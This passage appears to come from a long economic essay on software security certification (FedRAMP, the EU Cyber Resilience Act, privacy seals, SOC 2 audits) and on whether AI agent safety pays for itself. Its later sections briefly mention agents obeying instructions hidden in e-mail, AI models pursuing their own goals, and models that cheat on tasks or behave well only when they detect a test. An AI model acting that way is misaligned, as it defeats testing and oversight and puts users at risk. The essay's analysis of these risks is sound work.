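The US government had already begun to ask for these lists. In May 2021, seven months before Log4Shell, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told officials to set out how government suppliers should secure their software, including by providing ingredient lists. In 2022 the White House budget office required agencies to get a signed statement from suppliers that they followed secure development practices, but let each agency decide whether to ask for an ingredient list as well.

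Agencies did not need a statement for open-source software that they downloaded directly, since there was no supplier to sign one. But a company that built the same code into a product had to sign a statement about how it developed that product. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let agencies choose what evidence to ask for. The uniform requirement had lasted only a few years, which gave suppliers little time to change which components they used.

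A list also has limited value by itself. It does not show whether a product uses the vulnerable part of a component, and someone has to read it and act on it. But it can let buyers see unassured components that were previously hidden. In Akerlof's terms, it gives them some information about quality without banning anything.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has gone much further by making manufacturers legally responsible for the free code in their products. The Cyber Resilience Act became law in late 2024 and covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act sets different duties for the various people who handle open-source code:

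| Who | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who shares code outside any business activity | None | None |
| Foundation or other "steward" that supports code meant for commercial use | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, report some flaws and incidents | None |
| Manufacturer that sells a product containing the code | Secure the whole product, check its components, keep an ingredient list, supply security updates | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

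Suppose a company sells home routers that contain OpenSSL and a small library maintained by one volunteer. From December 2027, the company must take reasonable care that neither component makes the router insecure, and it must normally provide security updates for at least five years. If the company finds a flaw in the volunteer's library, it must tell the volunteer, who has no obligation to the company, and fix the router even if the volunteer has lost interest.

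The Act set an earlier date, 11 September 2026, for manufacturers to begin reporting flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer that learns of such a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. A company that doesn't know which components its products contain will struggle to meet these deadlines, so the reporting duty also gives it a reason to keep a list of them.

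The router company can respond to the main duties by paying someone to support the small library, maintaining its own copy, switching to a better-known component or writing the code itself. The cost of checking a component is largely fixed, so we should expect small manufacturers to cut back on components more than large ones, and little-known projects to lose more users than famous ones. Projects that can give buyers some evidence of security may gain users.

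The reporting duty cannot yet show whether these predictions are right. It also covers products already on the market, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by choosing different components for its next model. A drop in the use of small projects before December 2027 could come from early preparation for the main duties or from other causes.

Once those duties apply, researchers could estimate the Act's effect by comparing products it covers with products it exempts. The Act exempts medical devices and cars because they have their own security rules, but their makers use many of the same free components. If makers of routers and cameras drop little-known components after 2027 and makers of medical devices do not, the Act is a likely reason. The estimate would be too low if projects that improved their security for router makers also attracted makers of medical devices.

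## Use without approval, and approval without proof of security

A programmer who adds a free component without telling the purchasing department bypasses the employer's security requirements. Government agencies have done the same with cloud services, and office workers now do it with AI tools. Requirements can also fail when a product gains approval even though nobody has established that it is secure.

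### Federal agencies outside FedRAMP

US agencies have had to use FedRAMP for nearly all their cloud services since 2014. In a 2019 survey by GAO, 15 of 24 agencies said they did not always do so. One used 90 services without FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Of the 47 suppliers that answered, 31 said agencies had used their services without authorisation in fiscal 2017.

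The 24 agencies held 926 FedRAMP authorisations around that time. The 247 unauthorised uses, which were not in the official count, made up about a fifth of the combined total. The comparison is rough because some authorisations may have covered services that an agency no longer used, and agencies could report only the unauthorised services they knew about.

Agencies' later reports to OMB also had gaps. For the last quarter of 2022, nine agencies reported using unauthorised services, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, and fourteen reported using none. The departments of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury were not among the nine, yet both told GAO that they had used unauthorised services. They may have been referring to a different period, but GAO also found that OMB had not made sure the reports were complete.

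Officials at the two departments said that some of these services met specialised needs and that others were already in use before FedRAMP existed. To obey the rule, agencies would have had to switch off those older services while they were still working. OMB has since begun to check agencies' use more closely, and GAO accepted in fiscal 2025 that OMB had a working process. Some of the data now come directly from FedRAMP's list of services, which makes the entries for authorised services more accurate but does not help find services that nobody reported.

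### Staff who do not ask

Companies often know little about what their staff use. In 2015 the network equipment maker Cisco compared IT departments' estimates with its customers' network traffic. The departments thought their companies used 51 cloud services on average, but the traffic showed about 730. Cisco sold a service for finding such use, and a count like this gives one employee's file-sharing account the same weight as a system the whole company relies on, but the departments still underestimated the number of services by a factor of about 14.

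AI tools have spread in a similar way. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from a research group at MIT, found that 40% of companies had bought a subscription to an AI language model, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The sample was small, and some of those companies may have allowed personal tools. In a 2025 University of Melbourne survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies.

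Unapproved agents are riskier, because an agent can act with an employee's access to e-mail and files. In January 2026 Token Security, which sells tools for controlling such access, reported that staff at 22% of its customers were using Clawdbot, a free AI agent that had just become popular. The figure is better evidence of how fast unapproved use can start than of how common it is, because Token Security's customers are not a random sample of firms.

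### How unapproved use distorts the figures

Suppose 100 departments would use a platform if there were no security requirement (the figures are invented). With the requirement, 60 get approval, 25 use the platform without approval and 15 decide not to use it.

| | Departments using the platform | Apparent effect of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100 | – |
| Official count with the requirement | 60 | −40% |
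| Actual use with the requirement | 85 | −15% |

The official count understates adoption by 25 departments and makes the requirement look almost three times as harmful to adoption as it is. If officials later make approval easier and those 25 departments register, the count will rise by 42% with no new users, which will exaggerate the benefit of relaxing the rule.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using suppliers' records. In Demirer and colleagues' study of the GDPR, the cloud provider recorded every gigabyte its customers stored, whether or not anyone at the customer had approved it. Most evidence on security requirements is less complete, just as sales figures could not show how many employees used their own phones for work.

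A requirement can do harm even when it is widely ignored. A nurse who pastes patients' notes into a personal chatbot account gets some of the benefit of the platform, but the hospital has no contract with the supplier, no record of what she sent and no way to delete it. A strict rule could therefore leave the 25 departments less secure than a milder one they would have followed. The 15 that gave up may also be the most careful departments, or those with the most sensitive data.

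### Five years of review for GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. It includes e-mail and the meeting program Teams. In March 2026 ProPublica published a history of GCC High's approval. It drew on internal memos, e-mails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High for its own use in early 2020, as a sponsoring agency does before FedRAMP's final review, and soon deployed it. FedRAMP's reviewers received the documents that April. They asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it, because a single unprotected step could expose the data. Microsoft said the diagrams were too difficult to draw for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with e-mail. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper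 on its encryption strategy that didn't show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the talks and told Microsoft it would have to start again. By then the Justice Department could not easily stop using GCC High. Its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, who had approved the service, took Microsoft's side at a meeting that December. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to the approval.

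Other agencies had taken Justice's decision as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Defence contractors had bought it too. The Pentagon required contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as doing so.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team managed to examine only two of GCC-H's many services, e-mail and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". The team still favoured approval with conditions, because a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP authorised GCC-H on 26 December 2024 and warned agencies in an attached report that it carried unknown risks.

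Microsoft told ProPublica that it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has since met the conditions. It also said it never received the second team's findings. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, blamed the delay on the lack of a standard for the diagrams. He also argued that FedRAMP should accept the outside assessors' conclusions because it approves the assessors.

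GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. On that view the approval is defensible, since agencies could read in the attached report what FedRAMP did not know. But the 2024 White House policy called for rigorous reviews, and Eric Mill, one of the officials who wrote it, rejects GSA's description of FedRAMP's role. Many agencies also lack the staff to investigate a service themselves.

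The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and none of this proves that it is insecure. Several of ProPublica's sources are unnamed reviewers with their own work to defend, although the most damaging statements come from written records.

The case also complicates the criticism that FedRAMP keeps suppliers out. GCC High spread through the government during a review of nearly five years, helped by FedRAMP's website, which listed the service as "in process" for much of that time. A small supplier without a sponsor as large as the Justice Department could not have done the same. As the review went on, each new customer made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse approval. If FedRAMP had barred agencies from using the service until the review ended, it would have kept its power to refuse, but it would have held back adoption much more.

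A service could also be approved by an agency without meeting that agency's own rules. The Justice Department required a waiver for anyone other than a US citizen to maintain its systems. In 2025 its officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft's written security plan had not mentioned these engineers. The company says it told Justice officials before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

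### Who pays the assessor

Microsoft hired and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, as suppliers normally do under FedRAMP. The assessor writes its report for the agencies, but the supplier decides whether to hire the assessor again.

Suppose an assessor earns $60,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five years (these figures are also invented). If a harsh report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the assessor $150,000 on average. If exposure of a lenient report would cost the assessor $3 million in penalties and lost business, the assessor does better financially by being lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. Many assessors would be honest anyway, but a supplier who wants a lenient report needs only one assessor willing to write it.

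FedRAMP tried to get around this problem by encouraging assessors to tell it in confidence what they were unwilling to raise with clients or write in a report. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had hired, did so in 2020. Both reportedly said it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended GCC High. If the reviewer's account is right, an agency that relied on the official assessment knew less than FedRAMP's staff.

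Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA said assessors should record problems as formal findings, and that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. FedRAMP made leniency riskier for assessors by putting Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training.

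A supplier may also deceive an honest assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors accuse her of hiding a cloud platform's faults from its assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, says it reported the matter to the government itself.

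### Why untrustworthy websites bought seals

A weak certificate can attract the sellers it is meant to exclude. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, which websites displayed to reassure visitors.

Visitors could not easily tell which sites would send them junk mail or install unwanted software, but a company called SiteAdvisor tested for both. It entered a new e-mail address in each site's forms and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared its verdicts on about half a million popular sites with the lists of seal holders:

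| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Nearly 95% of the sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but they were slightly more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it.

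Operators of complex sites might want seals more, and their sites might also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with e-mail forms or downloads. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

The likely explanation is that untrustworthy sites had more reason to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, whereas a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains a lot from looking respectable. A strict examination would make such a site reform or go without the seal. But TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves, so a dishonest site could get the seal about as easily as an honest one. The seal therefore didn't meet Spence's condition for a useful signal, which is that good sellers find it easier to obtain.

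TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. It could charge a certified site up to $7,999 a year, and it earned no such fee from sites it rejected. Its terms forbade visitors to rely on its certificates, so it bore none of their losses. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and, by Edelman's count, none had led it to require a member to change anything.

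The seal seems to have become less reliable as more sites held it. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4%, presumably because these counts include less popular sites. Edelman had no early test results and assumed that each site had always behaved as it did later. The figures therefore show that worse sites joined over time, not that members' behaviour got worse. Reputable early members had given the seal a good name that later applicants could exploit.

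Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and relied on its verdicts. SiteAdvisor also penalised heavy junk mail and advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so some of the 50 sites may have kept every promise the seal required. TRUSTe (2006) made a similar objection to an earlier version of the study and said that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe also said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before being certified. Both sides could be right, because a site may improve to get a seal and still treat its visitors worse than the average site.

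BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better in the simple comparison, but the difference could easily be luck. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without the seal. The stricter checks also made approval slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 members in 2006. Where websites choose and pay their certifier, the less strict one may well attract more of them.

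### SOC 2 reports under suspicion

Suppliers also choose and pay the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports. Many suppliers now use compliance software that collects evidence and provides templates, and some makers of this software have business arrangements with audit firms.

In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused one such company, Delve, of producing false reports for hundreds of clients. The group said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and that draft reports contained conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence (Chio, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, 2026). *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS, 2026) reports a further accusation that Delve steered customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

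Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it provides software and does not conduct audits or issue reports. It later promised clearer labels on its templates and direct contact between clients and auditors. The allegations were still unproven when Chio wrote in May. Shared templates could explain much of the identical wording, but they would not excuse conclusions written before the evidence arrived. Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, so he stands to gain if buyers lose faith in audit reports.

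The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has warned of the same problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes audits that break professional standards by giving different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An empty report can look normal when read alone, so in May 2026 the AICPA advised accountants who check other firms' work on how to compare several. If they suspect a problem, they may choose about five reports by different partners and look for copied judgements. The guidance does not estimate how many empty reports exist, but the AICPA has little reason to invent a fault in its own members' work.

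Arrangements between audit firms and software companies can make the conflict of interest worse. An auditor who gets a hundred clients through one software company could lose them all by being too strict with a few. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns of contracts that limit an auditor's ability to set the scope of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. KPMG, which sells these audits, repeats the article's warning that undue influence and self-interest are the most common threats.

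### What the buyer's reward pays for

If buyers ask only whether a supplier has a certificate, the supplier has reason to spend its money on getting one rather than on security work the certificate doesn't cover. Suppose it can spend $200,000 either on an audit that brings in $500,000 of profit before the audit's cost, or on repairing a flaw that no auditor tests for. The repair would prevent $900,000 in losses, but $800,000 of those would fall on customers, who can't see whether the flaw has been repaired. The supplier will choose the audit, because it would gain $300,000 from the audit and lose $100,000 on the repair, even though the repair is worth more overall.

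The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strongly rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest. The effect on security depends on how closely the audit matches the real risks. Closing former employees' accounts to pass an audit also keeps out some attackers, but a supplier that can pass by filling in a template gets the same sales without that benefit.

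### Faults that audits find

Audits and reviews do find faults. One GCC High reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem every time it saw inside an opaque part of the system, according to minutes that ProPublica read. The assessment failed to protect agencies mainly because reviewers saw little of the system and could not act on what they found. In GAO's 2019 survey, almost half of the 24 agencies said that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but this was the opinion of officials who took part in the programme.

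GAO's own audits are firmer evidence that faults get fixed, because GAO works for Congress and the agencies it audits cannot replace it. In 2019 it found gaps in how four agencies had authorised cloud services, such as security plans that did not describe the controls and reports that did not summarise the test results. Its follow-up records show that agencies later fixed these problems, although the Environmental Protection Agency took until fiscal 2025 to complete one list of corrective actions. Most of the fixes were to documents, so they are better evidence that agencies responded to the audit than that data became safer.

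Customers also have to read the security evidence they receive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored security on only three of the eight. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review the security reports their suppliers sent. The sample is too small to represent the whole government.

The best evidence that payment affects an auditor's honesty comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were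 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors. Emissions are also easier to check than security, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again, while a second security assessor will catch only the flaws he or she thinks to look for. Still, the plants became cleaner once their auditors had less reason to please them, which suggests that a certificate's effect on security depends partly on who hires the assessor.

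## The claim that agent safety pays for itself

Some investors and AI companies argue that developers already have a good reason to make agents safe, because customers want to buy safe agents. If they are right, spending on agent safety earns back its cost and can fund more safety work, with less need for regulators or charities to push for it.

### Who makes the claim

Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has backed computer security companies for nearly two decades, uses cloud security as a precedent for AI safety in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025). It writes that early investment in security "didn’t slow cloud digital transformation – it actually enabled it". It expects AI to follow the same path and calls safety "an accelerant".

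Lightspeed's main example is Rubrik, which sells data backup with built-in protection against attackers. Lightspeed writes that after criminals shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, suppliers that had built security in from the start captured the market, and Rubrik's revenue later passed $1 billion. Lightspeed has invested in Rubrik. It has also invested in Anthropic, which it presents as proof of its thesis, and in Goodfire, Virtue AI and Cyera, which sell tools for examining, monitoring or defending AI systems.

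Rubrik is a poor guide to how much an AI agent's maker can earn from safety. Rubrik's customers are buying protection, so improving the protection directly improves the product. Companies buy agents to do work such as writing code or answering e-mail, and safety is one quality among several. Cloud services are a closer comparison, and price and speed probably explain most of their growth.

Anthropic, which sells AI models, makes a similar claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and the models that businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at Salesforce, a software company that works with Anthropic, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties because they thought Anthropic's model,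 Claude, was more secure. But Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work, especially coding, better than its rivals did.

Amodei has also described safety as a burden. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure and makes it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". This remark also flatters the company by presenting it as more careful than its competitors. The two statements are compatible if some safety work attracts customers and the rest only costs money.

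Hobbhahn makes the narrower claim in *The case for AGI safety products* that some products can make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer and also earn a profit. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. He considers tools for monitoring agents the clearest case, and his organisation, Apollo Research, is building one. He concedes that many parts of safety research would gain nothing from having to be profitable, and that a company can get "pulled sideways" from the main problem towards short-term profit.

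In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competitive pressure to release new models has led companies to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a model do what people intend. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. As evidence, he cites a marked fall during 2025 in the misbehaviour that Petri, an automated testing agent, drew out of leading models. He makes an exception of the developer xAI, so competition evidently did not have this effect on every company. The fall also does not show that customers paid for the improvement, since researchers' own concerns or the threat of regulation could have produced it.

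### Five links

For safety spending to sustain itself, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The spending makes agents safer.
2. Buyers can tell.
3. They buy more, or pay more, as a result.
4. The revenue reaches the firm that spent the money.
5. That firm spends again on safety.

Suppose a developer pays for research to stop its agents from obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in an e-mail. The research may fail. If it succeeds, a hospital choosing an agent may be unable to tell that this one is safer, or may still prefer a cheaper one. Even if the hospital is willing to pay for the safer agent, a competitor that has copied the method may get the sale. And if the developer gets the sale, it can spend the profit on a faster model instead of more safety research.

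One weak link can undermine the whole chain, even if the others are strong. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The evidence from Lightspeed and Anthropic is mostly about the third link.

### Paying once, and paying for the next round

The claim that agent safety pays for itself has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, each dollar spent on safety earns back at least a dollar. In the strong form, the returns from each round of safety spending fund another round at least as large.

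Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety work that brings in $30 million of extra revenue. At a 40% margin, that revenue yields $12 million in profit before the cost of the safety work. The developer is $2 million ahead, so the weak claim holds.

If the developer puts 20% of the $12 million profit back into safety, the next round is $2.4 million. If that money earns the same return, the round after it is $576,000, and all the rounds total about $13.2 million. To fund a second round of $10 million from these returns alone, the developer would have to put back 83% of the profit (10 divided by 12).

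In general, each round equals the one before it multiplied by three numbers: the revenue per dollar of safety spending, the profit margin and the share of profit that returns to safety. Here that is 3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.24. The weak claim needs only the first two to multiply to at least 1, while the strong claim needs all three to do so. The margin makes a large difference:

| Margin on the extra $30 million | Profit before the cost of safety | Does the $10 million pay? | Share of profit needed for another $10 million |
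|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $3.3 million | No | More than all of it |
| 25% | $7.5 million | No | More than all of it |
| 40% | $12 million | Yes | 83% |
| 60% | $18 million | Yes | 56% |

The 11% is Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes from Bloomberg. It is probably too low for this purpose. Operating margin is calculated after research spending, which doesn't rise with the number of customers, so an extra sale usually adds more profit than the average margin suggests. The return also improves if customers stay. If the same $10 million brought in $12 million of profit in each of three years, the developer would need to reinvest only 28% of the total.

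A company with plenty of money can fund a new round of safety work before the last one has made a profit. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Such a company can spend another $10 million on safety whenever it expects to earn more than $10 million as a result. The weak claim would then be enough to keep safety spending going, provided it held for every new round.

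The claim probably won't hold for every round of safety spending, because a developer can be expected to start with the faults that buyers care about most. If a second $10 million of spending adds $20 million of revenue, at a 40% margin it brings in only $8 million of profit, less than the spending itself. A developer that cares only about profit would stop after the first $10 million. This happens when buyers treat safety as a minimum requirement, as many corporate phone buyers seem to have treated security. Developers would then spend only as much on safety as buyers demand, which may be well below what would protect everyone else.

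For the same reason, a growing safety budget does not confirm the strong claim. If a company's revenue grows tenfold and its safety budget doubles, the added safety money may have come from customers who never thought about safety.

The strong claim is more plausible for a company that sells only safety tools, because improving the tools improves its business. If a maker of monitoring software put 90% of its $12 million back into its monitors, the next round would be $10.8 million and spending would grow by 8% a round. Hobbhahn suggests that AI safety could become a huge market, comparing it with computer security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market.

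A developer's owners can also decide to spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, explains that the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty permits Anthropic to spend more on safety but sets no minimum share of profit that it must spend. Any spending on these grounds deliberately gives up profit, so it cannot count as evidence that safety pays for itself.

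### Who collects the return

A safety improvement can be worth more to customers than it costs and still lose money for the developer. Suppose an improvement costs the developer $10 million and saves three business customers $6 million each, or $18 million in total. If each customer bargains the price down to half of what the customer saves, the developer collects $9 million and will not make the improvement.

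Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this problem formally. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first decides how much safety training data to buy, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money, so a firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*. Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for having too little data, and *β* measures how quickly more data help. If *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

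The developer loses nothing directly from an accident, but it can charge more for a safer model, so it has some reason to invest in safety. It may still invest too little, because its work helps every firm but it collects only part of each firm's gain. The formulas give a rough estimate of the shortfall. Suppose the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, the developer has half the bargaining power, and its data carry over only partly to the firms' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the formulas). The developer then buys about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the whole industry's profit. The firms make up the difference with their own training, so their products are just as safe, but at a higher total cost.

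Some of Tsoy's results support the claim that safety pays. In the model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. However, the model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

A developer can also lose the return on its safety research to other developers. If it publishes a method that cost $10 million to find, a rival may be able to adopt it for far less. Buyers then have two safe agents and no reason to pay extra for the first. Lightspeed praises Anthropic for sharing much of its safety research with the industry. This sharing makes other companies' agents safer, which is good for the public, but it weakens the fourth link.

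A developer can still profit by being first, or from skills that others can't learn from a published paper. It could also keep its methods secret, which protects its revenue but leaves other developers' customers with less safe agents. So the more a firm relies on safety as a competitive advantage, the less its safety work helps anyone outside its own market.

### Harm to people who are not customers

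Hal Varian observed that computer users will pay to protect themselves but hardly at all to protect Amazon, and this applies to agents as well. In Lightspeed's own example, Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, while estimates of the total damage ran into billions of dollars. The company bore some of that damage, but petrol stations across the south-eastern United States also ran dry, and the drivers who queued there had no say in how much Colonial spent on security.

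Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says that firms using unverified agents keep the gains and spread the risk across society.

The usual reply is that governments can make developers pay for the harm. Suppose a repair costs $2 million and prevents $1 million in expected losses for customers and $5 million for outsiders. Customers will pay at most $1 million for it, so the developer leaves the fault alone. If the law made the developer liable for a fifth of the harm to outsiders, the repair would also save it $1 million in liability and would break even. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends such liability rules and suggests that investors should value AI companies partly by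 how well they can insure and guarantee what their agents do.

Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, so a repair costing $20 million is worth making. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million and it will not make the repair, even if it is fully liable. Compulsory insurance or a rule that applies before any harm occurs could correct this.

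*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a catastrophe harms every competitor, whether it wins or loses. The risk therefore cancels out of each firm's decision about when to release its system, so a worse catastrophe would not deter any of them. A loss that fell only on the firm responsible should not cancel out, which is an argument for penalties that a government can collect before a disaster.

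If a law requires a safety measure and every developer complies, developers spend the money because of the law, even if customers indirectly cover the cost through prices. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment, but a very strict standard can lower profits enough to slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

A second reply is that the same methods often protect both customers and outsiders. Kahn reports that many business customers consider Claude harder than other models to trick into revealing company secrets or explaining how to make a biological weapon. A company pays to protect its secrets, and the public also benefits from the safeguard against weapons. Hobbhahn gives the similar example of access controls, which keep dishonest employees away from sensitive systems and also restrict an AI model pursuing its own goals.

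The strength of this reply depends on whether methods that work on today's agents will work on much more capable ones. Hobbhahn expects the systems that automate AI research to be larger versions of current ones, and calls the arguments for such a transfer "really important" to his case. The overlap is also incomplete today. A filter that spots customers' account numbers can't recognise a dangerous virus, so someone has to pay for the extra work, and a company that wants the filter only to protect account numbers has little reason to do so.

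### Safety that buyers cannot see

Buyers can reward only the safety they can observe, and many failures are too rare for one buyer to find. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, a hospital that tries it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. Someone would have to run about 300,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. A developer that spends its money on a reassuring website may therefore win the hospital's order as easily as one that spends it on removing the fault, much as dishonest websites once bought privacy seals.

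Independent testing is the natural answer, because one laboratory can run the 300,000 tasks and share the results with every buyer. It helps most with failures that show up in ordinary use, and less if an agent behaves well only when it detects a test. Hobbhahn reports that since late 2024 researchers have seen early versions of this behaviour, including models that take account of their situation when they cheat on a task.

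Tests also lose value when developers train their models to pass them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, welcomed automated auditing as "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", a score researchers can keep trying to improve, though he added that it was not perfect. A lower score is good news if the model also behaves better outside the test, but if developers tune models to this one test, the score could improve much faster than the behaviour. An outside laboratory can reduce the problem by keeping some of its tests secret, as long as it does not depend on the developer for its income.

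### When reliable agents do more

Some of what customers buy as safety is competence. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. An agent that reliably follows instructions is less likely to delete the wrong file. It is also more useful, so companies will give it more work and access.

A safer agent can cause more harm in total if people use it more. If an agent makes 10 harmful errors in a million tasks and its developer halves the rate, a million tasks will produce five errors. But if the improvement leads customers to give it three million tasks, the total rises to 15. The outcome is better if the new tasks come from people who would otherwise have used a more dangerous agent, because some of the 15 errors then replace a larger number that the other agent would have made.

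The profits may also go into making models more capable. In the earlier example, $2.4 million went back into safety and $9.6 million was available for anything else. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, told Kahn that the company makes specialised products only if they help to solve a problem in general-purpose AI or create a "flywheel effect" that speeds progress towards superhuman AI. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI. Profits from customers attracted by safety could therefore speed up the development that makes more safety work necessary.

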